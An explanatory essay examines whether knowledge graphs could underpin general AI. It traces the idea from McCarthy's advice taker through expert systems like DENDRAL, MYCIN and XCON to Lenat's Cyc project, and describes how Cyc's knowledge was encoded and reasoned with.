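# Can knowledge graphs be the foundation of general AI?

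## What is a knowledge graph, and what would it mean to build general AI on one?

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which named relations connect named things. For example, the relation "capital of" runs from Paris to France. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972 but dates its modern use to 2012, when Google announced the Google Knowledge Graph. Amazon, Microsoft, Facebook and many other companies followed with their own. Wikidata, one of the largest public knowledge graphs, is mostly the work of volunteers. It held over 90 million objects and over a billion relationships in 2021, according to *Knowledge graphs* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2022).

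Companies use such graphs to answer searches, recommend products and connect scattered databases. A bolder idea, decades older than Google's announcement, is that a machine with human-level intelligence must be built on a large store of explicit knowledge that somebody has written down statement by statement. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc in 1984 to build that store. Others think stored facts are useful but not essential, and they now have a strong new argument, because chatbots can answer questions on a wide range of subjects without any such store. How strong that argument is depends on exactly what the bolder idea claims, and we need some vocabulary to work that out.

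### The terms

Hogan and colleagues say the definition of a knowledge graph is contentious, and they adopt an inclusive one: a graph of data "intended to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world". Its nodes represent things, and its edges represent the relations between them. An edge and the two nodes it connects make one fact, usually written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Paris, capital of, France).

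The labels mean nothing to a computer until people agree what they cover. An ontology states that agreement formally, listing the categories and relations that a graph may use and the rules about them. Hogan and colleagues give the example of the word "event". The Olympics is not an event in an ontology that requires every event to have exactly one venue and one starting time, but it is in one that allows several venues. Neither ontology is wrong, because an ontology records a convention, and its usefulness depends on how many people adopt it.

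A knowledge base is any store of explicit facts and rules that a program can reason with. A knowledge graph is one kind. Another is the set of rules inside an expert system, a program that solves problems in one specialty using rules taken from human experts. Inference means deriving new statements from what the store contains. For example, given that Santiago is the capital of Chile and that all capitals are cities, a program can infer that Santiago is a city. The first statement fits in a single edge between two named things, Santiago and Chile, but the second requires a rule or an ontology because it applies to every capital.

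Common-sense knowledge is what nearly everyone knows and nobody writes down. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) describes it as the knowledge an encyclopedia's writers would assume their readers already had, such as that an object cannot be in two places at once. On that description, a graph containing everything in an encyclopedia would still lack common-sense knowledge.

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text. It stores its knowledge in numerical weights rather than in separate statements that a person could read and correct one at a time.

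### A small graph at work

Suppose a graph holds six triples:

- (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw)
- (Marie Curie, married to, Pierre Curie)
- (Marie Curie, discovered, polonium)
- (Pierre Curie, born in, Paris)
- (Warsaw, capital of, Poland)
- (Paris, capital of, France)

It also has one rule: if X is married to Y, then Y is married to X.

Suppose someone asks where Pierre Curie's wife was born. The program starts at the node for Pierre Curie and looks for an outgoing "married to" edge. The graph stores none, because its only marriage edge runs from Marie to Pierre, but the rule supplies the missing triple, (Pierre Curie, married to, Marie Curie). The program follows that edge to Marie Curie, then her "born in" edge to the answer, Warsaw. Formally, the query is a pattern with two unknowns, (Pierre Curie, married to, *x*) and (*x*, born in, *y*), and answering it means finding values of *x*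 and *y* that make both triples true.

Even simple rules are useful in a knowledge graph. Chaudhri and colleagues describe the Wikipedia page for the Swiss town of Winterthur, which listed four twin towns but left out Ontario, California, although Ontario's own page named Winterthur as a sister city. Programs couldn't easily spot the mismatch because "Twin towns" and "Sister cities" were just headings in two articles. Wikidata has a single relation for both, which its editors defined as holding in both directions, so a query program can infer the missing link.

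But a person or a program outside the Curie graph had to interpret the English question, matching "wife" to the "married to" edge and "birthplace" to the "born in" edge.

A child who understands birth could say whether Pierre Curie's mother was in Paris on the day he was born, but the program can't work this out from the graph. The graph has no node for his mother, and adding her name would not help, because nothing in it connects a birth with the mother's whereabouts. The program lacks a general rule, roughly that a mother is in the same place as her baby at its birth. This rule applies to everyone, including people whose mothers appear in no database, and it relates two people, a place and a time, which is more than a bare triple can hold. It could be added as a second rule, but working out whether she could have had supper in Warsaw the same evening would require further rules about childbirth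 and nineteenth-century travel.

Hogan and colleagues explain two conventions that determine what the program answers in the meantime. Under the closed-world assumption, anything the graph neither contains nor implies counts as false, so the program gives the absurd answer that Pierre Curie's mother was not in Paris. Under the open-world assumption, a missing edge may be true or false, so the program answers "unknown", which avoids a false claim but doesn't help the person asking.

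### What counts as general AI, and as understanding

General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), here means a system that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the quality of its thinking. This wording follows *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which makes the idea measurable by drawing on the tests that psychologists use on people. One of the tested domains is general knowledge, which explicitly includes common sense. A fair test of the bolder idea needs a definition like this, which requires broad knowledge but doesn't specify the form in which a system holds it.

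Many people would reject this definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the term has no agreed meaning, since the same system can pass or fail depending on the definition used. In September 2026, for example, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists.

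That same month, Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* quoted Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who puts the arrival of general AI years earlier, with the first large language models. The article also quotes Joscha Bach, a pioneer of the field, who thinks that a truly intelligent system should not need to take in the whole internet and that today's machines do not qualify. If Agüera y Arcas is right, the bolder idea about knowledge graphs is already refuted, because nobody built those models on a store of hand-written facts.

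Understanding language means working out what a sentence means in context, well enough to answer a question about it, draw a conclusion from it or act on it. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) also defends a definition based on performance, in which a domain is a set of questions and an agent understands the domain if it can answer them satisfactorily. The set is usually too large to ask every question, so a test can only raise or lower our confidence that the agent understands the domain.

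Many researchers think performance is the wrong way to judge understanding. As Mitchell and Krakauer describe in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022), these researchers argue that a language model has no experience of the world and no mental model of it, so training it to predict words teaches it the form of language but not the meaning. Mitchell and Krakauer also cite a 2022 survey that found language-processing researchers starkly divided. The disagreement has continued with newer models. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), the answer still depends on which account of understanding one adopts, since a system may fall short on accounts that require a satisfactory inner model of the world. Defining understanding by performance probably does favour language models, and readers who hold the stricter view have reason to allow for that. The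 advantage of such a definition is that experiments can provide evidence of whether a system meets it.

### The foundation claim and the resource claim

The bolder idea, called here the foundation claim, is that general AI must be built on a large store of explicit knowledge. Its classic statement is *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987). Edward Feigenbaum had helped build some of the earliest expert systems, and the argument starts from their record. They performed well inside their specialties because their builders had given them the relevant knowledge, but they failed ridiculously just outside. For example, a program for diagnosing skin disease might diagnose measles in an old car with reddish spots. A person in an unfamiliar situation falls back on more general knowledge, such as that living things get diseases and cars are not alive. On this view, the remedy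 is to give the machine that general knowledge too.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, show what such a store would buy. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? The program has six rules to work with:

- People love their children.
- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Learning that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
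- Happy people smile.
- Anyone who sees an event knows who did what.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling and combines this assumption with the rules until it reaches a contradiction, after about half a dozen steps. It concludes that the person is smiling, and the steps explain why. Because every rule has exceptions, this is a strong argument rather than a proof.

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum conjectured that intelligence required only more knowledge, not new reasoning methods. Lenat and Marcus later made a weaker claim. They hold that a trustworthy general AI will need both a formal store of knowledge and a language model, which makes explicit knowledge necessary but not sufficient. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025) also calls a curated body of knowledge necessary for more human-like reasoning. It cites a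 survey in which 61.8% of participants thought human-level reasoning would take at least 50% symbolic techniques. Symbolic techniques include far more than stores of facts, so the figure doesn't measure support for knowledge graphs.

The resource claim is that a store of explicit knowledge is useful in some situations but depends on something else that understands language. People who hold it can accept that Wikidata is valuable, and can agree with Chaudhri and colleagues (2025) that curated rules work better than learning from data when a program has to calculate income tax. But they deny that the rest of intelligence rests on the store. Facts can enter a graph from text, for example. Chaudhri and colleagues (2022) take a sentence that calls Albert Einstein a German-born theoretical physicist, from which software can extract (Albert Einstein, born in, Germany). The software has to make sense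 of the sentence before the graph can hold the fact, just as something had to make sense of the question about Pierre Curie's wife before the graph could answer it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum reply that understanding sentences itself takes knowledge. The pen in "the box is in the pen" is an enclosure, while the pen in "the ink is in the pen" is a writing implement. Grammar isn't enough to tell them apart, but knowing how big boxes are helps. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether understanding language depends on having knowledge or the other way around.

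### Four parts of the foundation claim

The foundation claim is really several assertions, and evidence can sink one while the others stay afloat. For a knowledge graph to be the base of general AI, all of the following would have to be true:

1. Intelligence needs a great deal of knowledge about the world.
2. That knowledge must be explicit.
3. It must be in place before the machine can understand language.
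4. A graph is an adequate form for it.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's Knowledge Principle is that a system performs a task at a high level mainly because of the specific things it knows about that task. Both sides can accept this. Language models contain an enormous amount of knowledge, so their success is consistent with the principle, which doesn't show that anyone should build a graph.

Explicitness is more contentious. Lenat and Feigenbaum require it of "much" of a system's knowledge, but not all. They argue that builders can never foresee how a program will later use a given piece of knowledge, so each piece should be a separate object that other rules can inspect, check and repair. Chaudhri and colleagues (2025), who want more explicit knowledge, concede that language models do very well on tasks that require world knowledge, though most of what they know is implicit and comes with no formal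 guarantees. If a system like that counts as general AI, explicit knowledge is not necessary for intelligence. It could still be necessary for making a system "trustworthy", which Lenat and Marcus emphasize, because a machine as capable as any educated adult might still be very hard to audit.

Lenat and Feigenbaum's 1987 research programme set out three stages. First, people would slowly write a broad knowledge base by hand. Once it was big enough, the machine would learn faster by reading, and at the frontier of human knowledge it would make discoveries. Lenat and Feigenbaum were explicit that a machine could not get the initial knowledge by learning. A system that learned language and knowledge together from raw text would prove them wrong about the order, even if they were right about everything else.

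Lenat himself, however, came to reject the idea that graphs are adequate. Cyc began with a format much like today's knowledge graphs, but by the late 1980s its builders had replaced it with a far richer logical language, CycL. Lenat and Marcus dismiss restricted formats like the first one as "baby-talk", and they illustrate the need for a richer language with two sentences, "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother". All Swedes have the same king but not the same mother, yet many knowledge graphs would record the two sentences in the same way.

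Cyc in its mature form is therefore a logical knowledge base, not a knowledge graph. Its record is direct evidence on whether knowledge must be explicit and whether it must come before language, but only indirect evidence on graphs. If Cyc had led to general AI, that would not have supported the use of triples, which its builders had abandoned as too weak. Its failure is harder to interpret. If Cyc's richer language was not expressive enough, triples do not seem to be either. But Cyc's staff wrote tens of millions of assertions by hand, whereas Wikidata divides the work among more than 20,000 active editors and companies such as Amazon extract much of their product data automatically. If the labour of writing everything down held Cyc back, its failure is weaker evidence against graphs than it would be if the knowledge base had been finished and had still not produced general intelligence.

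## Why did AI researchers come to see knowledge as the missing ingredient?

At a symposium in England in November 1958, John McCarthy proposed building a thinking machine on stated facts. He had coined the term "artificial intelligence" a few years earlier. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) describes a program called the advice taker. People would improve it by telling it things in declarative sentences, much as they would instruct another person, and they would need to know very little about how it worked.

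In McCarthy's example, someone at a desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts with the facts that the desk and the car are at home and that the home and the airport are in the same county. It also has rules, such as that a person can walk anywhere within the home and drive anywhere within the county. From these it should deduce that the person must walk to the car and then drive to the airport. McCarthy deliberately left out the fact that one can drive from this home to this airport. A county with 1,000 known places has 499,500 pairs of places, and nobody memorizes a statement about each pair, so giving the program the right one in advance would be cheating.

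In the discussion afterwards, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the idea half-baked. He asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that mattered, and McCarthy had no complete answer.

Most AI researchers at the time expected intelligence to come from better reasoning, and Lenat and Feigenbaum later counted even the advice taker as an example of this approach. The best-known attempt was the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began in 1957. It compared the current state of a problem with the goal, searched for a move that would reduce the difference, and repeated the process. This worked on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where a few rules define every legal move. Outside such puzzles, the possibilities multiply too fast to search. With ten options at each step, there are ten billion ways to take ten steps,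 and a computer ten times faster can look only one step further ahead.

### Semantic networks and frames

Other researchers worked on how to store knowledge so that a program could find it. In the 1960s Ross Quillian represented the meanings of words as a semantic network, in which labelled links connect concepts. To compare two words, Quillian's program searched outwards from both until the paths met. A network like this also avoids a lot of repetition. If "canary" links to "bird" and "bird" links to "animal", the network can store the fact that birds have wings at "bird", and the program can work out that canaries have wings by following the link.

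Marvin Minsky's frames, from the 1970s, each group together what people expect of a familiar kind of thing. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, an article from the late 1980s, gives the example of entering a room, where people expect a desk or a chair but not an ocean. A frame for "room" has slots for things like furniture and windows, and the slots can hold default values that the program uses until it learns otherwise.

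Knowledge graphs descend from semantic networks and frames. A semantic network already has nodes and labelled edges, and a frame can be converted into triples by making its name the subject, each slot a relation and each value an object. But neither format determines how much knowledge a program needs.

### DENDRAL's shrinking search

DENDRAL, which Edward Feigenbaum and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg started at Stanford in 1965, gave the first strong evidence on that. It worked out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and laboratory measurements. Lenat and Feigenbaum report what happened with one typical formula, C20H43N, as the program's builders added one source of knowledge after another:

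| Knowledge added | Structures left to consider |
|---|---|
| What can exist in three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom forms | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for reading mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

First principles removed only about a sixth of the remaining candidates. The rules for one laboratory technique then removed all but one of the rest. Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that a computer 43 million times faster could have searched the original possibilities blindly, but asking chemists how they avoided searching was much easier.

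### How an expert system reasons

Edward Shortliffe and colleagues applied the same lesson to medicine with MYCIN, which they built at Stanford in the 1970s to advise doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN stored information about a patient as triples, much like those in a knowledge graph. Each triple carried a certainty factor from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

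The medical expertise was in a separate set of rules, which grew to about 500. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) gives RULE036 as an example: if an organism is gram-negative (the result of a laboratory dye test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (it grows without oxygen), then there is "suggestive evidence", with a certainty factor of 0.6, that it is *Bacteroides*.

Suppose a doctor wants to know which organism is infecting a patient. MYCIN works backwards from that question. It collects the rules that can conclude something about an organism's identity, including RULE036, and checks their conditions. If a condition requires a fact that MYCIN lacks, it looks for another rule that could supply that fact. If no rule can, it asks the doctor.

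Say the dye test and the shape are certain (1.0 each), but the evidence that the organism is anaerobic is weaker (0.8). MYCIN takes the lowest of the three numbers and multiplies it by the rule's own certainty factor:

0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48

If a second rule supports the same conclusion with a strength of 0.5, MYCIN closes half the remaining gap to certainty:

0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74

Another rule then uses the diagnosis to recommend treatment. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) gives an early version that lists five drugs for *Bacteroides*, with clindamycin and chloramphenicol at the top.

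MYCIN's certainty factors look more precise than they needed to be. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, the MYCIN team's own account of these numbers, describes a 1979 experiment by William Clancey and Greg Cooper. They rounded the certainty factor in every rule to 0, 0.5 or 1 (or the negative equivalents) and reran ten meningitis cases. The recommended treatment changed in only three. This suggests that MYCIN's performance came mostly from the connections in its rules rather than from precise numbers. Part of the explanation, though, is that one drug often works against several organisms, so a different diagnosis can lead to the same prescription.

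### Were expert systems any good?

The same ten cases come from *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), which tested MYCIN against doctors. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose difficult cases of meningitis from hospital records. Each case received ten prescriptions: one from MYCIN, five from Stanford specialists in infectious diseases, three from less senior Stanford doctors and students, and one from the doctors who had originally treated the patient. Eight outside experts rated the prescriptions without knowing who had written each one, or that one of the prescribers was a computer program.

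The experts rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five specialists, 57.5% for the original treatment and 30% for a medical student. MYCIN also covered every treatable infection, while the student missed three.

MYCIN's lead over the best specialist was only two ratings out of 80, so the result is better evidence that it matched the specialists than that it beat them. Ten cases is also a small sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, and people had done some of the work by writing the summaries of the patient's history, examination and laboratory results that MYCIN used. Still, a program with a few hundred rules had performed about as well as specialists at a hard task.

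Commercial success came with XCON, originally called R1, which checked orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could order parts that didn't work together, or leave out something essential, and DEC's technical editors had to catch the mistakes. *R1 And Beyond* (Polit, 1984), an account by a DEC employee, says many attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built XCON from rules. With enough knowledge of the task, McDermott wrote in *R1* (1980), the program "simply recognizes what to do" at each step, so it hardly had to search. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to the lecture notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. *Time* put the savings at $25 million a year.

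Other companies followed. Time reported that DuPont had 200 such systems in use and expected to have 2,000 by 1990.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

To write MYCIN's rules, a medical expert would usually state a piece of knowledge in English and a programmer would translate it into code. Experts found some of this hard, particularly choosing the certainty factors. In a 1976 email discussion reprinted in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, Jan Aikins of the MYCIN team passed on a Stanford professor's warning that even if Stanford's specialists could agree on the numbers, specialists on the East Coast probably wouldn't.

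The work continued after a system was finished. XCON had about 750 rules when DEC received it in 1980 and 2,500 a few years later, because DEC kept changing its products. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves, and the company later set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to train more people.

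This slowness and expense became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A company could tolerate it for one valuable task, but it would be a much bigger problem for anyone trying to write down everything an ordinary person knows.

### Why the systems were brittle

Expert systems also made mistakes that no expert would make. Lenat and Feigenbaum illustrate this with an imaginary skin-disease program that diagnoses measles in a rusty car because the car has reddish spots. No rule checks whether the patient is alive, because no doctor would think to mention it. Adding that rule would exclude the car, but the program could still diagnose measles in a child covered in red paint.

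*Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) illustrates the lack of common sense with MYCIN, a medical expert system. For a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of fluid loss long before then. A doctor would know to treat the diarrhoea as well, so MYCIN was reasonably safe as long as its user had the common sense it lacked.

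McCarthy called such systems brittle, meaning that they are hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind and usually give no sign that they have reached their limits. MYCIN's ontology included bacteria, symptoms and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. It could not represent what would happen to a patient over time, so it could not answer questions such as when the patient might go home.

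More rules might fill some of these gaps, but in the lecture's *Common Sense Knowledge* section, McCarthy argues that rules like MYCIN's are probably the wrong form for common sense. For example, a person who knows that objects often make a noise when they collide can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain why there wasn't one. A MYCIN-style rule ties a fact to one procedure, so the programmer would have to write the fact again for each use. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* makes the related criticism that MYCIN's rules are compressed versions of deeper models of disease, which justified the rules but were not in the program.

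### Why Lenat's discovery programs stalled

Writing knowledge down is slow, and Douglas Lenat had already tried having a machine discover it instead. In the 1970s he wrote a program called AM, which started with 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting new concepts. One heuristic was to look at extreme cases. AM applied it to numbers with very few divisors and arrived at the primes. Its successor, EURISKO, could also revise its own heuristics, and Lenat ran it for several thousand hours of computing time in half a dozen fields.

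Both programs produced surprising results at first, then stopped. Lenat had expected computing time to be the limit, but he concluded that the programs had started with too little knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum turned this into a general rule that a system that starts with little knowledge will not learn a lot quickly.

This diagnosis is plausible, but confirming it would have required running a program similar to AM or EURISKO with a much larger starting store of knowledge, which did not exist. The programs might also have stalled because they represented new ideas poorly, which was the limit Lenat had hoped to find.

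### From expert systems to a store of everything

In a 1987 paper, which they expanded in 1991, Lenat and Feigenbaum set out what they considered the three major findings of AI so far: the Knowledge Principle, the Breadth Hypothesis, and the claim that researchers should test their ideas by building large programs that can surprise them. Expert systems supported the Knowledge Principle, which is that competence comes mainly from specific knowledge of the task. Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that 50 to 1,000 rules are enough for competence at many useful tasks, and that doubling that number goes much of the way to full expertise.

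The Breadth Hypothesis holds that when specific knowledge runs out, an intelligent system must fall back on more and more general knowledge, or draw analogies with specific knowledge from distant subjects. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagine a factory where somebody accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. People would realize that the machine can still handle large parts but that small ones might fall through. A typical expert system for scheduling factory work would have no description of the base plate.

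They called the evidence for the Knowledge Principle "overwhelming" and the evidence for the Breadth Hypothesis "strong", but said there was only a "moderate" basis for their plan to write a large store of knowledge by hand and then have the machine learn by reading and discovery. They estimated that the store would need just under a million frames, which would take one person about two centuries to write, or a team ten years and $50 million.

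McCarthy read a draft and wrote to them in June 1987. He thought it a substantial contribution, but said that everyone had always accepted the need for specialist knowledge, so they must mean something stronger. He also asked whether people could add rules to teach MYCIN about time, or that bacteria are organisms, or whether they would have to rewrite it from scratch with a new ontology. He guessed that it needed a new foundation, onto which the old rules could move more or less intact. That left open the question of how to avoid having to replace the foundation again every five years.

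McCarthy's other main worry was how a system would combine knowledge. Suppose a system has a frame for horses and a frame for children's birthday parties, but nothing that connects the two. If somebody proposes bringing a horse to a party to give rides, the system has to work out whether the horse suits the children's ages, what to do about frightened children and whether everyone else should stand and watch. McCarthy thought this clearly required logic or something equivalent, and he found nothing about it in the draft. If he was right, even a machine with a million frames could be unable to handle situations that any parent could.

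A larger gap in the argument is that DENDRAL and XCON showed only that knowledge beats blind search, not that hand-written knowledge beats knowledge a machine acquires in some other way. In the 1980s no machine could acquire nearly enough knowledge to make that comparison. Lenat and Feigenbaum partly acknowledged this when they called hand-crafting the fastest method "in the 80's". But they were dismissive of neural networks, the main alternative, listing "If only our neural net were big enough" among wishes about how simple intelligence might have been.

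Children are also an awkward case for Lenat and Feigenbaum, since nobody gives a baby a million written statements. They replied that evolution has prepared the brain to learn the right things and to receive visual input already sorted into edges, shapes and movements. That's a fair answer to anyone who thinks learning can start from nothing, but it also suggests that a machine might need a good way of learning more than a stock of facts about water and birthday parties.

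Expert knowledge is also unusually easy to write down. DEC decided which parts were in its own catalogue, and its editors could say when XCON had made a mistake. Common sense is harder to write down because nobody has a catalogue of it and people rarely notice they are using it. Lenat and Feigenbaum advised against using their approach on tasks that need a lot of common sense until a project like Cyc succeeded. They thought the only way to find out how much knowledge was needed, and what the obstacles were, was to try to build the whole store, which Lenat's team had been doing since 1984.

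## How did Cyc try to encode common sense, and what did it achieve?

Cyc began in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, that American technology companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project. MCC offered Lenat ten years of funding for a single project, which few universities or companies could match. In 1995 the team became a private company, Cycorp, where Lenat worked until his death in 2023.

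### Starting from an encyclopedia

Cyc's first plan was to encode a one-volume desk encyclopedia. Lenat and colleagues argued in 1985 that there was no alternative to encoding all the world's knowledge "down to some level of detail". People would have to rewrite the encyclopedia's text by hand, because programs of the time could get practically nothing out of raw text.

They planned to do this in two phases. By 1988 a small group would encode about 400 articles, each of a different type. Then 10 to 50 lightly trained workers would add the other 30,000 by 1993, mostly by copying the closest existing article and changing whatever was different. Someone adding Britannia metal, for example, would start from the article on pewter, a similar alloy. Most articles were one paragraph long, and at a paragraph a day the job would take about 150 person-years.

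This schedule depended on the work getting easier. In late 1985, each new article still needed dozens of new common-sense entries. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles, the rate would fall to one new entry for every ten articles. They planned to use machine reading only if manual entry fell behind, but Lenat and Feigenbaum made it a full stage of their three-stage programme in 1987.

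The first article the team tried was about coke, the fuel. It described coke as a hard, gray, porous substance that is left when coal is heated without air and that people use to extract metals from ores. After recording this, the team listed what the writer had assumed readers already knew: half a piece of coke is still coke, fuels store energy for later use, and factories run a process because what comes out is worth more than what goes in.

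The team then moved each fact up to the most general concept it applied to. For example, they had written a long description of irrigation, but nearly all of it applied to transporting things in general. After moving it there, they could quickly add evaporation, clouds and rain, because these also transport water.

Lenat and colleagues were surprised by how much of the unstated knowledge was about economics and human motives. By the end of the 1980s they had decided that the unstated knowledge was what Cyc mainly needed, and the articles themselves mattered much less. In 1995 Lenat called this automating "the white space in documents" and gave some examples:

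- People eat only while they are awake.
- Nobody has memories of the future.
- Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

According to Lenat and Marcus, the staff found such statements by reading random pieces of text and looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader to resolve an ambiguity. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" were changed to "roof", it would refer to the barn. A reader can tell because they know that horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff would generalize the first of these facts to "animals have heads", then add that an animal normally has only one head, keeps it for life and does not share it with another animal.

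### What common sense would add to an expert system

Lenat and colleagues illustrated the benefit with a rule from an imaginary medical program that if a patient answers yes when a doctor asks "Do you have X?", then the patient has X. The rule has many exceptions. Someone building an ordinary expert system would have to think of them all, or add them one by one after wrong diagnoses.

Cyc would instead store general facts about asking questions. Asking is a form of communication, which works only if the listener understands and the speaker wants to get the message across. Asking also involves remembering, which works only if the memory is accurate. The program could negate each of these requirements to list exceptions to the doctor's rule. The patient may have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer or not wanted to tell the truth, or the doctor may have misunderstood the reply.

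This example shows how general knowledge could be a good answer to brittleness, since nobody had to foresee that patients lie. But Lenat and colleagues chose the example and the facts that went with it, so it doesn't show how often Cyc would have the right knowledge when a real program needed it.

### Statements, exceptions and contexts

In CycL, the logical language that replaced Cyc's original format, a basic statement consists of a relation followed by the things it relates. For example, (isa Napoleon Person) says that Napoleon is a person. This is a triple in a different order, but a CycL relation can also connect three or more things, as in "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio". Rules use variables. In simplified form, this one says that all people are mortal:

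(implies (isa ?X Person) (mortal ?X))

CycL gives each event its own name so that anyone can keep adding details about it. Suppose a relation called "gave" connects John, Mary and a book. It has no place for the date or the location, and there would always be another detail to add a place for. Once the event has a name, CycL can record the giver, the receiver, the book and the date as separate statements about it.

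Almost every statement in Cyc is true only by default. One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, although heart surgery is an exception. Cyc originally attached a numerical certainty factor to each statement, much as MYCIN did. Lenat came to think this was a mistake, because nobody knows whether the chance of seeing a nose is 0.99982 or slightly less, yet a difference in the fourth decimal place could determine which of two rules prevailed. With dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules, the system became unmanageable.

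The team kept numerical likelihoods only where they had real statistics. Elsewhere, they could state that one assertion was less likely than another, and the program collected arguments for and against each conclusion and compared them. For example, given that Pingu was a bird, the program concluded that Pingu could fly, but it withdrew that conclusion if someone added that Pingu was a penguin.

Other statements conflict because they apply to different situations. You can see people's noses in a lit room, but you cannot see anything in total darkness. Cyc keeps such statements in separate microtheories, which are groups of statements that share the same assumptions. When the program uses a statement from one microtheory in another, it must add any assumption that the second one lacks. In the microtheory for the dark room, the statement about noses becomes "you can see people's noses if there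 is enough light", which does not contradict the darkness statement.

Microtheories can also inherit from one another. A Christian and an Islamic microtheory can contradict each other on whether Jesus was the son of God while both inherit the statement that Abraham was a prophet. The knowledge base as a whole can therefore contain contradictions, as long as each microtheory is consistent, but a person or program still has to work out which microtheory applies.

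Writing general statements also saved a lot of work. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common types of living things, would take on the order of a hundred million statements. Cyc's staff instead loaded the biological classification of species and added one rule: two groups share no members unless one is part of the other.

### Why was Wellington sad?

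John McCarthy suggested a pair of sentences for Cyc to understand: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Readers immediately take it that the Duke of Wellington outlived Napoleon and had heard about the death, although neither sentence says so. In their 1985 paper, Lenat and colleagues worked out by hand what a program would need in order to reach the same conclusions. They started with four pieces of general knowledge:

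1. People react to an event only if they are conscious of it and interested in it.
2. To be conscious of an event, a person must be alive and must either witness it or hear about it.
3. A person cannot be in two places at once.
4. A person lives for one continuous stretch of time.

Suppose the program has already interpreted Wellington's sadness as a reaction to Napoleon's death. Rule 1 implies that Wellington was conscious of the death, and rule 2 that he had either witnessed it or heard about it. If another stored fact places him somewhere other than St. Helena that day, rule 3 implies that he did not witness it, so he must have heard about it. News of a death arrives after the death, so Wellington was alive at some later time. He had been alive earlier, when he fought Napoleon. Rule 4 implies that he was alive throughout the time in between, so he outlived Napoleon.

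The program would need more knowledge to explain why Wellington heard of Napoleon's death. Lenat and colleagues added that people spread news about the famous widely, and that important contemporaries and bitter enemies are especially likely to hear it. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, nobody would expect Wellington to know. A deeper explanation is that people pass on news to seem important and listen to it because they are curious. Cyc was meant to try the rule about fame first and use the deeper explanation only if that rule failed.

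This explains how Wellington heard the news, but not why he was sad. A rule that people are glad when their enemies die would give the wrong answer, so someone would have to add another rule about respected rivals. Lenat later recalled that the notes and diagrams for the two sentences covered about 150 feet of wall.

### More than a thousand ways to reason

In principle, a single general program called a theorem prover could do all of Cyc's reasoning by combining statements according to the rules of logic until it reached an answer. But this is extremely slow when there are millions of statements to choose from and the language is as expressive as CycL.

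Cyc's builders therefore store each statement both in a clear logical form and in other forms that suit faster, specialized reasoning modules. To determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way, for example, the theorem prover would have to find a chain of statements leading from the city to the state, the country, the planet and so on. One module works out all such chains in advance and stores the results, so it can look up the answer in a single step. Another balances chemical equations, and a third solves quadratic equations.

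When Cyc receives a question, the most efficient module that can make some progress runs first. The others then work on what remains, and this repeats until Cyc has an answer or runs out of time. Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023.

The theorem prover remained as a last resort. The staff switched it off in the early 2010s, after noticing that more than a million queries in a row, over decades, had reached it and timed out. According to Lenat and Marcus, the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a bit faster.

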